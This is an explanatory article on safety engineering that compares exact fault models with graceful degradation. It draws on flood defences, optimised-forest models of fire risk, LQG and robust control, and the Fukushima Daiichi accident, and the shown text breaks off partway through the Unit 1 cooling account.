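# Graceful Degradation and Exact Fault Models in Safety Engineering

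## Fault models, cliff edges and graceful degradation

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, buildings and industrial plants from harming people when something goes wrong. Engineers often start by listing the faults and outside events that a system must survive. They then design the system around that list and show by calculation or test that it survives everything on it. A known weakness of this method is that a design fitted closely to its list may fail catastrophically when a real event goes beyond it.

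Suppose a town lies beside a river, at the two-metre mark on the river gauge, and engineers protect it with a concrete wall set in an earth bank. From the flood records they conclude that the wall must hold back a river level of 4.5 metres for up to three days. That requirement is the *fault model*, the stated set of faults, with their number, size and kind, that a design must survive. Computer engineers also call it the fault hypothesis. For a nuclear plant it is called the *design basis*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines in its safety glossary as the range of conditions and events that designers take explicitly into account, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits.

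The builders put the top of the wall at 5 metres. The extra half metre is the *margin*, the distance between the worst condition a design must meet and the condition at which it fails. *Exceedance* is the amount by which a real fault goes beyond the fault model. A river of 5.2 metres exceeds the model in size, by 0.7 metres, and a second flood in the same week exceeds it in number. A drifting barge that rams the wall exceeds it in kind, and a higher wall would not have helped.

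When the river is at 5 metres, the streets are still dry. At 5.1 metres, water runs over the top of the wall and scours away the soil behind it. The wall loses its footing and tips over, and the river comes through the gap and floods the town up to three metres deep. This is a *cliff edge*, a point at which a small change in conditions produces a sudden large change in the state of the system. The IAEA glossary describes severely abnormal conditions that arise from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small deviation in a parameter or an input.

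Walls have failed this way. The case study *New Orleans Levee System (Louisiana, 2005)* attributes 46 of the more than 50 breaches during Hurricane Katrina to water and waves coming over the top, and lists erodible levee soil and the lack of armouring behind floodwalls among the causes.

### A step or a slope

On a graph of the town's loss against the height of the flood, the line stays at zero up to 5 metres. If the wall then collapses, the line jumps almost straight up to the value of everything in the low streets. If the wall stays standing while water pours over it, the line rises gradually, with wet cellars at 5.1 metres and ankle-deep streets a little higher. The second case is an example of *graceful degradation*, in which loss of function or harm grows gradually as the fault grows, with no sudden total loss.

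A higher wall moves the step in damage to a higher river level but does not remove it. If *X* is the year's highest river level, *c* is the level at which the wall collapses and *D* is the damage when it does, the expected yearly loss is roughly P(*X* > *c*) × *D*. Raising *c* reduces the probability of collapse but not *D*, which may increase because the river is higher when the wall collapses.

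Mens and Klijn (2015), in *The added value of system robustness analysis for flood risk management*, quantified this for the IJssel, a branch of the Rhine in the Netherlands. They simulated floods in five versions of the valley. In the existing version, the embankments should hold a flow of 2,560 cubic metres per second, which the river reaches on average once in 1,250 years. Two alternatives raised this design flow by about 260 cubic metres per second, one with higher embankments and the other with lower floodplains that gave the river more room. The remaining two had "unbreachable" embankments, which water could run over but not break.

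For each version of the valley, Mens and Klijn plotted damage against flow and scored the curve by its steepest point. A score of 1 means that one extra cubic metre per second never adds much damage. The existing valley scored 0.4, meaning that at the steepest point one extra cubic metre per second added about 60 per cent of the largest damage anywhere in the study. The versions with higher embankments and with more room for the river also scored 0.4, while both unbreachable versions scored 1. The higher embankments also made a flood more damaging when it came, because more water went through the breach.

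The study assumes that its unbreachable embankments never breach, and it leaves out what they would cost. It therefore measures the benefit of graceful degradation only for people who already have such embankments.

Since Katrina, New Orleans has lined the inside of key stretches of levee with mats of reinforced turf, so that water coming over the top should not erode the soil. According to PreventionWeb, the US Army Corps of Engineers expects about five feet of water in the city if a storm overtops the armoured levees, compared with 15 to 20 feet in the lowest places after Katrina. The five feet is a forecast, because no storm had yet overtopped an armoured section when PreventionWeb reported it. *Low probabilities*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, predicts a similar benefit where water runs over a dike without breaking it, with a smaller flooded area and, above all,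 considerably fewer potential casualties.

### Fail-safe design, redundancy and layers of defence

Graceful degradation is easily confused with several related safety ideas. When a *fail-safe* system fails in an expected way, it ends up in a harmless state. If the town's wall has a gate for boats, a fail-safe gate drops shut when the power goes off. The gate stops working at once and completely, but this does no harm because shut is the safe position. The design only covers failures that somebody expected, such as a power cut, so a tree trunk wedged under the gate could still keep it from shutting.

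*Redundancy* means having more than one unit able to perform the same function, such as two pumps that clear seepage from the streets. If either pump can do the whole job, the loss is zero with one broken and complete with both broken, which is a step again. Two half-size pumps would degrade more gently, since one breakdown leaves half the capacity. If both pumps stand in the same low pump house, one flood can disable both. This is *common-cause failure*, in which several redundant units fail from one shared cause. A standard remedy is diversity, which the IAEA defines as giving redundant units different attributes, such as different working principles or manufacturers.

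*Defence in depth* is a series of protective layers, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The town might have a second bank behind the wall, and an evacuation plan in case the second bank fails too. For nuclear plants, the IAEA glossary sets out five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to limiting the radiological consequences of a large release. Layers can break one big step into several smaller ones, but only if they fail independently. A second bank of the same height and soil adds little protection against a flood that the first could not hold back.

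*Passive safety* is protection that physical processes supply without power, signals or operator action. A lowered, stone-lined stretch of wall that spills excess water into a meadow would be passive, and it would also make the town's protection degrade gradually. The concrete wall is passive too, but it fails suddenly by falling over, so passive safety does not guarantee graceful degradation.

### Brittle and ductile systems

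Materials scientists already have terms for sudden and gradual failure. Glass is brittle and holds its shape up to some load before shattering, while mild steel is ductile and bends a good deal before it breaks. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) applies these terms to engineered systems. Stress is the amount by which a parameter exceeds its tolerance. Hardness is the level of performance within the tolerance, and ductility is the level of performance outside it. Brittle fracture is a sudden, steep decline in performance, and ductile fracture is graceful degradation. The paper defines brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility.

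Their central picture has two performance curves. One system performs better within its limits and then drops steeply; its rival performs less well but declines gently. Which to prefer depends on a sum:

utility = P(inside tolerance) × hardness × value of normal operation + P(outside tolerance) × ductility × value of operation beyond the limit

An engineer who sets the chance of going outside tolerance at zero will always choose the harder system. One example is a communications network that holds some bandwidth in reserve. With a larger reserve, the network supports fewer users but cuts off fewer calls in progress.

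The analogy is more useful as a vocabulary than as a theory. In metals, rapid cooling or added impurities change the crystal structure, which makes the metal both harder and more brittle. No mechanism that general links performance to brittleness in a network or a dike. Bush and his co-authors also give conflicting advice on where in a chain of components to put the most brittle one. They recommend the end of the chain based on their simulation, but the start in a later passage on data transmission.

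The comparison is almost literal for dikes. Den Heijer and Kok (2022), in *Assessment of ductile dike behavior as a novel flood risk reduction measure*, call a dike ductile if it fails slowly and its breach grows slowly or stays shallow. They modelled the Grebbedijk, a dike on a Dutch branch of the Rhine, once with its real clay core and once with a sand core. The yearly probability of failure was 5.8 in 100,000 for clay and about 17% higher for sand, at 6.8 in 100,000. The expected cost of flooding, added up over future years, was €30.3 million for clay and about 58% higher for sand, at €47.8 million. Most of the difference in cost comes from what happens after the dike starts to fail, because a slower, smaller breach lets in less water before the river drops. The model is simple (it treats the land behind the dike as perfectly flat), but it shows how two designs with similar failure probabilities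 can differ greatly in expected harm.

### The argument for looking past the limit

The case against relying on an exact fault model alone can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineers check every design against a finite list of faults.
2. Optimising the design removes whatever strength the list does not require.
3. Faults outside the list occur.
4. Beyond the list, the loss can be total.
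5. So engineers should also judge a design by how it behaves past its limit.

In their survey of fault tolerance in computing, Reghenzani and colleagues (2023) observe that no system can tolerate an unlimited number of hardware faults, and that safety standards therefore set precise fault rates for compliance.

The claim about optimising describes a tendency, so it needs evidence case by case, such as den Heijer and Kok's work on Dutch dikes. They observe that designers mainly try to meet the flood standard at the lowest cost, which leads them to prefer brittle dikes with a sand core. Before the standards existed, builders tended to use clay in high-risk places. The authorities have responded to high risk with a stricter standard, and the result, in den Heijer and Kok's words, is "stronger but still brittle dikes". The next section describes a mathematical model that isolates the same effect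 in a forest laid out to survive known patterns of sparks.

A flood standard itself implies that floods will sometimes exceed the fault model. A wall built for the once-in-1,250-years flood has about a 4 per cent chance of meeting a bigger one within fifty years, even if the statistics are right. Unforeseen kinds of fault are harder to deal with, because nobody has a probability for a fault that nobody thought of. *Assumption coverage* is the probability that the faults which occur fall within the fault model, and estimating it for unforeseen kinds of fault is largely a matter of judgement.

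The word "can" in the fourth premise matters because many systems fail gently without anyone having planned it. The argument therefore supports a duty to examine how a system fails, but leaves open whether a gentler design is worthwhile in a given case. Nuclear regulators already accept part of this argument. Their rules include *design extension conditions*, which are accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still consider. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists margins adequate to avoid cliff edges among the lessons of the Fukushima accident.

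One objection is that a design that degrades gracefully only has a longer list of faults it can withstand. Turf mats, for example, hold up to some depth of overflow and tear away beyond it. The Dutch water research foundation STOWA defines a "delta dike" as one that is highly unlikely to fail in conditions above the design standard, but doesn't specify how far above. Every such design does have a limit, but graceful degradation is still useful because most exceedances are small, at least where larger floods are rarer than smaller ones. A claim that a design degrades gracefully is incomplete, however, unless it states that limit.

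### The case for exact fault models

Many engineers would put more emphasis on the fault hypothesis, which states the faults a system must tolerate, than on graceful degradation. In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, a talk about computers for cars and aircraft whose controls have no mechanical backup, Kopetz (2004) called it "the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system". Without a precise fault hypothesis, designers do not know which faults to design for, testers do not know what to test, and a licensing authority has nothing definite to approve. Graceful degradation also costs money and adds complexity, and each added part can fail in its own way.

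The cost objection holds in some cases, but in den Heijer and Kok's, the brittle sand dike needed larger dimensions than the clay one. Kopetz proposed a second fault hypothesis for rare events, such as a massive disturbance that briefly stops all communication and several computers, and a "never-give-up" strategy that starts when the first hypothesis no longer holds. In his scheme, the exact boundary of the first hypothesis is also useful for determining when the system must switch to that strategy.

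## A mathematical case: designs optimised for a known hazard

Budgets, habit and mistakes all shape a real dike or reactor, so it is hard to tell how much of its fragility comes from optimisation. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of optimisation. In the late 1990s the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle built such a model around an imaginary forest. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they used the title term for systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output in the face of a known hazard. They argued that such systems cope very well with the disturbances they were tuned for, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

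Their forest is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on a random cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The *yield* is the share of the grid that still holds trees after the fire, averaged over all possible spark locations. A full grid has a yield of zero, because any spark burns every tree. Random planting does best when roughly 60 per cent of the cells hold trees, since above that density one connected cluster spans the whole grid.

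A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid of 32 × 32 cells and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield the most. The yield passed 0.9. The trees ended up in compact blocks separated by thin firebreaks of empty cells, which were denser where sparks were more common.

This forest's exact fault model assumes one spark, drawn from a known distribution, and firebreaks without gaps. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next block. If sparks start landing evenly on a grid planned for a bell-shaped distribution, large fires become more common than small ones, roughly in proportion to their size. Randomly planted forests have neither weakness, but their yield is much lower.

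### How large each patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replaced the grid with continuous land, which let them solve the problem with algebra. The forest has a total area of 1, firebreaks divide it into patches, and a spark burns the whole patch it lands in. The calculation uses these symbols:

- *r* is a position in the forest, and *p*(*r*) is the density of sparks there, meaning the probability per unit of area that the spark lands at that spot.
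- *s*(*r*) is the area of the patch that contains *r*, and so the area that burns if the spark lands there.
- *a* is the yield lost for each unit of length of firebreak, and *g* is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches.
- *d* is the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a forest.
- *F* is the total cost of the firebreaks, as a share of the forest.

The mean yield *Y* is what remains after subtracting the expected fire and the firebreaks:

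Y = 1 − ∫ p(r) s(r) dr − F, where F = agd ∫ s(r)^(−1/d) dr

Larger patches need less firebreak but lose more trees in a fire. In two dimensions, the two costs at any point add up to *ps* + 2*ag*/√*s*. This sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to *s* is zero, which happens when *p* = *ag*/*s*^(3/2). For any number of dimensions, the best patch size is

s(r) = [ag / p(r)]^(d/(d+1))

In a forest the exponent is 2/3, so land with a thousandth of the spark density gets patches a hundred times as large.

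The formula also determines how often fires of each size occur. If sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that a spark lands where the spark density is between *p* and *p* + d*p* is proportional to d*p*. Since *p* = *ag*/*s*^(3/2) in the best layout, the probability density of a fire of size *s* is proportional to *s*^(−5/2), and the share of fires larger than *s* falls as *s*^(−3/2). This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in *s* reduces that share by the same factor, here about 32. In *d* dimensions, the exponents are −(2 + 1/*d*) and −(1 + 1/*d*). Simulations by Newman and colleagues, on a line of 10,000 cells and a grid of 128 × 128, gave slopes close to these predictions.

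### A forest with a risky half and a quiet half

To see what happens when the sparks change, let *ag* be 0.0002. With square patches, this corresponds to firebreaks 10 metres wide in a forest 50 kilometres on each side. Half of the forest gets 99.9 per cent of the sparks and the other half gets 0.1 per cent. The spark densities are therefore 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 in the risky half and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 in the quiet half.

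The formula gives patches of about 0.0022 of the forest in the risky half and 0.215 in the quiet half. The firebreaks take up 0.47 per cent of the land, and about nine-tenths of their length is in the risky half. The expected loss is 0.999 × 0.0022 + 0.001 × 0.215, or 0.24 per cent of the forest. (The example treats patches as a continuum. A quiet half made of 2.3 patches is not something a forester could lay out.)

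If the sparks are split evenly between the two halves, the expected loss becomes 0.5 × 0.0022 + 0.5 × 0.215, or 10.9 per cent, about 46 times as much as before. If the forester had spent the same amount on firebreaks but made all the patches equal, each patch would cover 0.71 per cent of the forest, and the expected loss would be 0.71 per cent wherever the sparks landed.

| Layout | Land under firebreaks | Expected loss, sparks as planned | Expected loss, sparks spread evenly |
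|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the planned sparks | 0.47% | 0.24% | 10.9% |
| Equal patches | 0.47% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| Tuned, with a 1% chance of even sparks | 0.51% | 0.22% | 3.4% |

The equal patches lose three times as much as the tuned ones if the forester is right about the sparks, and about a fifteenth as much if the sparks turn out to be even. The tuned layout loses less on average unless the chance of even sparks is above about 4.5 per cent. Whether tuning is a mistake therefore depends on a probability that the forester may be unable to estimate.

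In the last row of the table, the forester allows a 1 per cent chance that the sparks will land evenly, and optimises for the mixture. This raises the expected spark density in the quiet half from 0.002 to about 0.012, and the best patches there shrink from 0.215 to 0.065 of the forest. If the sparks land as planned, fire and firebreaks together destroy or take up only 0.02 per cent of the forest more than in the fully tuned layout. If they land evenly, the expected loss is more than two-thirds lower than in the tuned layout, so most of the fragility in this example comes from treating an unlikely change as impossible.

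Each percentage point of the sparks that moves from the risky half to the quiet half adds about 0.21 percentage points to the expected loss, so the average damage grows steeply but steadily. The damage from a single fire, however, jumps at the boundary, because a spark just inside the quiet half burns a hundred times as much forest as one just inside the risky half.

### Paying to avoid the largest fires

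Large fires are a problem even when the sparks land exactly as planned. Under a power law they are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, and a forester who maximises the average yield accepts them as part of the bargain. Newman and colleagues compare this with gambling, where a player who always maximises the expected return is certain to go broke eventually. They proposed a risk-averse alternative, "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD, which scores each fire by the utility

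u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, the score is the surviving share of the forest, and the best design is Carlson and Doyle's. Lower values of α count large fires more heavily. When α is below zero, losing the whole forest scores minus infinity, so the best design never allows it. Small fires still follow the power law, but large ones become much rarer. At α = −5, the power law holds over only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes.

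Making the largest fires rare reduced yield only slightly. On a 128 × 128 grid with a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, the mean yield fell from 0.904 for the ordinary optimum to 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5, losses of 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. These figures are for one grid where firebreaks took away little yield, and Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could certainly be larger in other models.

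They measured the yields with the sparks as planned, and only conjecture that COLD designs also cope better with changed sparks or broken firebreaks. The largest patches are smaller, so they expect less to burn when a spark lands in the wrong place or a gap joins two patches. The forest with two halves gives the conjecture some support. With α = −3 and the same spending on firebreaks, the quiet patches shrink from 0.215 to about 0.148 of the forest, and the expected loss under even sparks falls from 10.9 to 7.5 per cent. Aversion to large losses therefore helps, but much less than allowing for a 1 per cent chance of even sparks.

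Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, simulated a change in the hazard. They divided a 128 × 128 forest among different numbers of owners, each of whom planted to maximise the yield of their own plot. A single owner corresponds to Carlson and Doyle's forester. The owners planned for lightning that was most common in one corner. The researchers then moved the centre of the lightning to random places and measured the yield again. The move reduced the yield significantly less in forests with 16 to 1,024 owners than in the forest with one owner. Each owner had put firebreaks around their own plot, including in places where a single owner of the whole forest would have seen no need for them. With fewer than 256 owners, the yield under the original lightning pattern also stayed fairly close to the best possible.

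But the same forests had more large fires under the original lightning, and the number grew with the number of owners. Having few large fires and coping with a changed hazard are therefore separate properties. This weakens the reasoning behind the COLD conjecture but doesn't refute the conjecture itself.

A system can also become overspecialised without a planner. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes simulated forests that reproduced, mutated and competed for a limited number of places. The "hares" survived or died according to the damage from a single spark in each generation, while the "tortoises" competed on their average result over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, which left room for more trees, and they outnumbered the tortoises for long periods.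 Then a spark would land in that corner and kill nearly all the hares. Engineers who refine a design against a short record of accidents risk the same outcome, because the record may not include the rare event.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Twenty years before the forest model, Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, found a similar weakness in feedback control. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures what a machine is doing and continually corrects it. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method, the designer writes down a linear model of the machine, assumes random noise of known strength, and calculates the controller that minimises the average of the squared errors plus the squared control effort. A filter in the controller estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator turns the estimate into a correction.

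Both parts are optimal if the model is exact. Engineers also want to know the *stability margin*, which is how wrong the model can be before the corrections make the errors grow. The gain margin is the tolerable change in the strength of the corrections, and the phase margin is the tolerable delay, in degrees of a cycle. When a controller can measure the whole state perfectly and needs no filter, a generous margin is guaranteed. The strength can halve or increase without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed once a filter is included.

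He proved it with a counterexample. His machine has two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and it is unstable if left alone:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The prime marks a rate of change. The controller sets *u* and receives only the measurement *y*. The random disturbance *w* has strength σ, and the measurement noise *v* has strength 1. The controller minimises the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², where *q* is the weight on errors relative to control effort. The best regulator gain is *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the best filter gain is *k* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

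Suppose now that the real actuator is *m* times as strong as the model assumes, so that *m* = 1 means a perfect model. The system can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Two of them depend on *m*, and the one that matters when the actuator is too strong is the constant term:

1 + (1 − m) f k

It reaches zero when *m* = 1 + 1/(*fk*), and the system is then no longer stable. With *q* = σ = 60, the square roots are both 8 and both gains are 10, so the limit is *m* = 1.01. A controller that is optimal for the designer's model therefore fails if the actuator is 1 per cent stronger than the designer thought. Raising *q* and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, yet control engineers had often raised them hoping to make a design less sensitive.

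*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reworks the example for a digital controller that acts ten times a second. With the paper's settings, the system tolerates only a 0.07 per cent rise in gain and 0.07 degrees of extra phase lag.

The controller's cost function contains no penalty for relying on the exact strength of the actuator, just as the forest's expected yield contains almost none for leaving the quiet half exposed. But the controller has a true cliff edge, since it still works at *m* = 1.009, while at 1.011 the errors grow until something breaks or saturates.

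Doyle's counterexample shows only that LQG controllers are not guaranteed to have good margins. Many do, and his machine is a difficult case because the same disturbance pushes both variables. If the disturbance acted only on *x*₂, where the control also acts, the designer could recover nearly all of the lost margin by assuming a very strong disturbance when designing the filter. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a formula for how much modelling error a particular LQG design is guaranteed to tolerate. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as designers using older methods already did.

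### What robust control changed

Doyle's result helped to motivate *robust control*, in which the designer states how wrong the model might be before optimising anything. The designer specifies a nominal model and a set of possible deviations from it. For example, the designer might allow an error of 10 per cent in the machine's response to slow movements and 100 per cent in its response to fast vibrations. The controller must keep the machine stable under every deviation in the set, and the designer looks for good performance only among controllers that meet this requirement.

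One of the main tools is H-infinity control, which limits a loop's peak amplification across all frequencies. LQG, by contrast, minimises an average over them, so it can allow a sharp peak at one frequency if amplification is low elsewhere. At a frequency where signals are strongly amplified, even a small modelling error can make the loop unstable. Another tool, μ analysis, checks a design against several separate uncertainties at once, such as an unknown mass and an unknown delay.

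MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, describe a current design problem in which minimising noise leaves little margin for stability. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, uses feedback to keep its suspended mirrors aligned, but the feedback adds noise that can hide faint signals. MacMillan and McCuller modelled one alignment loop at the Hanford site and calculated the LQG controllers with the least noise. All had phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. Because the detector's operating conditions drift, controllers with such small margins could lose stability in ordinary use.

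They then looked for the quietest controller whose peak amplification stayed below a chosen limit, γ. This keeps the phase margin at or above about 1/γ radians, so a limit of 1.27 gives 45 degrees. Their controllers reached margins of about that size, and noise rose as the margin grew. At the same phase margin as the hand-tuned controller LIGO had been using, the best calculated controllers reduced the loss of detection range about tenfold. This comparison used a model of one loop, not a trial on the detector, but it suggests that a poorly optimised design may be able to improve in both performance and robustness before it has to trade one for the other.

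### How far the models reach

Carlson and Doyle describe their forest model as "at best remotely connected with forest management". They cite cascading power grid failures and the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket as examples of the same sensitivity, but these are analogies, and the model contains nothing specific to either.

The grid version also understates how much land protection takes up. Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that a firebreak is always one cell wide, however large the grid. A line of empty cells across a grid with *N* cells on each side therefore uses 1/*N* of the land, which shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. On a large enough grid, a forester could prevent practically all fire damage while giving up almost no land, whatever the pattern of sparks. Newman and colleagues avoid this by giving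 firebreaks a fixed cost per unit of length.

Real fires don't match the predicted power law either. In the formula of Newman and colleagues, the share of fires above a given size falls with an exponent of 3/2, but in records of real fires the exponent is about 1/2. A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a real fire only about three times rarer, rather than the predicted 32 times. Manning and colleagues attribute the gap to an assumption that patch sizes vary smoothly from place to place, which is reasonable only where firebreaks are dense. A related model, which divides a fixed budget of protection among separate categories of fire, gives an exponent of 1/*d*, or 1/2 for a forest.

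Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, found that this second model closely fitted four sets of fire records, from the western United States, Alaska, Australia and American wildlife reserves. They asked whether the fit might be accidental. Their detailed simulation of fires in southern California produced similar statistics without any explicit optimising. The shape of the curve is also weak evidence for any one mechanism. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* fits five different heavy-tailed distributions to Californian fires, and all five capture the main pattern. However, the case for fragility requires only limited resources for protection and a designer who puts them where the known hazard is greatest, so it doesn't depend on the exponent.

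Robust design also has a limit, because the designer still has to specify what the design should be robust against. MacMillan and McCuller note that H-infinity control needs its own precisely defined weights, and that reusing the noise weights from LQG would not improve robustness.

The equal patches in the forest are a robust design in this sense. For a given amount of firebreak, they minimise the worst expected loss over all possible distributions of where a single spark lands. The forester no longer needs to know where the spark will land, but still assumes that there will be only one and that the firebreaks will hold. Two sparks would usually burn two patches, which doubles a small loss. A wind strong enough to carry embers across a ten-metre firebreak could spread the fire through the whole forest, whatever the size of the patches.

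## Fukushima Daiichi: a tsunami higher than the design basis

The forester in the model plans for one hazard, but a real plant has to withstand several, and a choice that protects it from one can expose it to another. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed struck Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Both exceeded what the plant's original designers had assumed. The earthquake did no notable damage to the safety equipment, but the tsunami arrived less than an hour later and disabled almost all of it. Within four days, the cores of three reactors had melted.

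### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Control rods stop this chain reaction by moving into the core and absorbing the neutrons. A rapid automatic shutdown using the rods is called a *scram*. Units 1 to 3 were running at full power when the earthquake began, and all three scrammed as designed. Units 4 to 6 were already shut down for maintenance.

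A scram ends the splitting but not the heat. The fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive, and they go on releasing *decay heat* for years. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the decay heat *P* as a share of full power *P*₀:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here *t* is the time since the scram and *T* is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. After a year of running, decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after the scram, 1 per cent an hour later and 0.5 per cent after a day. Unit 1 produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after its scram the core still gave off about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the level drops until the fuel is exposed. The zirconium tubes around the fuel then react with steam and produce hydrogen, and the fuel melts.

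Cooling at Fukushima Daiichi depended on electricity to run pumps or at least to control valves. The plant drew this power from the grid, or from diesel generators if the grid failed. If the diesels failed too, batteries powered the instruments and controls. Seawater pumps on the shore carried away the decay heat and cooled most of the diesels. A later section describes two reactors that can shed decay heat without any power.

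### The wave the designers assumed

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's owner, received its permit for Unit 1 in 1966. The permit set the design-basis tsunami height at 3.122 metres above the local harbour datum, which is a little below mean sea level. The figure came from tide records of the 1960 tsunami, caused by a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres south of the plant.

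According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, engineers elsewhere also worked from historical records at the time, but they commonly added a margin by increasing the magnitude of the largest recorded earthquake and assuming it would strike at the nearest possible point. TEPCO did neither when estimating the tsunami. The records showed no large earthquake under the seabed facing Fukushima, and the designers took that as support for the low figure.

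The natural ground at the site stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it and put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres. The lower ground made cooling water cheaper to pump, and the digging reached firm rock for the foundations. With a wave of 3.1 metres, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 seemed to have almost 7 metres of margin.

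| Year | Basis of the figure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as recorded at Onahama | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Simulation by the Japanese civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1–4, 15.7 m at the site's southern end |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
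| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

After the standard-method revisions, TEPCO raised the seawater pump motors. It made the new estimates voluntarily, and the regulator never formally reviewed them, so the licensed design basis was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident. The tsunami therefore exceeded the licensed figure by about 10 metres and the highest figure TEPCO had acted on by about 7 metres.

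### The shaking and the water

The shaking was close to the design basis, as accounts of the accident often say, only if the design basis is taken to be the version revised in 2008. Unit 3 was originally designed for an east–west acceleration of 275 gal (one gal is a centimetre per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity). The 2008 revision raised this to 441 gal. The earthquake reached 507 gal there, 15 per cent above the revised figure and 84 per cent above the original.

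In *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) estimates that the shaking exceeded the revised design figures by at most about 25 per cent. It judges this too little to disable safety systems, based on an earlier earthquake at another Japanese plant and studies of how equipment breaks. Japanese seismic rules had left generous margins because they required designers to calculate the load in several ways and use the most demanding result.

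The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Switchyards and pylons met only ordinary industrial standards, and several lines shared the same pylons. One falling pylon disconnected both lines supplying Units 5 and 6. The plant's design basis included losing the grid, and 12 of its 13 diesel generators started automatically. The other was out for inspection.

A Japanese parliamentary inquiry suggested that the earthquake might also have broken a pipe or stopped a diesel generator at Unit 1. The IAEA rejects this because the plant's records show that the diesel generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps, which suggests that the tsunami stopped them.

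The first wave reached the plant about 40 minutes after the earthquake. According to the IAEA, it was 4 to 5 metres high, and the sea barriers, which TEPCO had built for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came ten minutes later and ran up to 14 or 15 metres. The earthquake had also lowered the ground by about two-thirds of a metre. Water covered the pumps on the shore, surrounded the main buildings and poured into their lower floors. It stopped 11 of the 12 running diesels, though not all in the same way:

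| Diesel generators | Location | Cooling | Effect of the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at Units 1–4 | Basements of the turbine buildings | Seawater | Flooded |
| One each for Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared building | Air | Stayed dry, but water ruined their switchboards in the basement |
| Four at Units 5 and 6 | Basements | Seawater | Stayed dry, but lost their cooling when the shore pumps flooded |
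| One at Unit 6 | Ground floor of its own building | Air | Kept running |

Water also reached all the high-voltage switchgear in Units 1 to 5, which distributes power to the pumps, so even a working power line or diesel generator could not have supplied the usual equipment. In Units 1, 2 and 4, the batteries or their connections flooded within 15 minutes. The shared control room for Units 1 and 2 went dark, and operators could no longer read the pressure or water level in either reactor.

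TEPCO's written procedures for losing both grid power and the diesel generators assumed that the batteries would last eight hours. The company had no procedures for losing the batteries as well.

### How the three cores melted

Unit 1 lost its cooling first, although it had a system that needed no pump. In its *isolation condenser*, steam from the reactor flowed into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back down by gravity. After the scram, the condenser cooled the reactor vessel so quickly that the operators repeatedly switched it off, as their procedures required, and it was off when the tsunami arrived.

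A fail-safe feature made the condenser harder to restart. Its control circuits detect broken pipes, and they automatically close the valves in the line if they lose battery power. Closed valves are harmless after a leak, but they were harmful at Unit 1 because the condenser was the only cooling that could have kept working. The operators tried to reopen the valves that evening and got no response, probably because other valves inside the reactor's containment had shut. The IAEA could not establish the exact order in which the power sources failed, so the final position of each valve remains uncertain.

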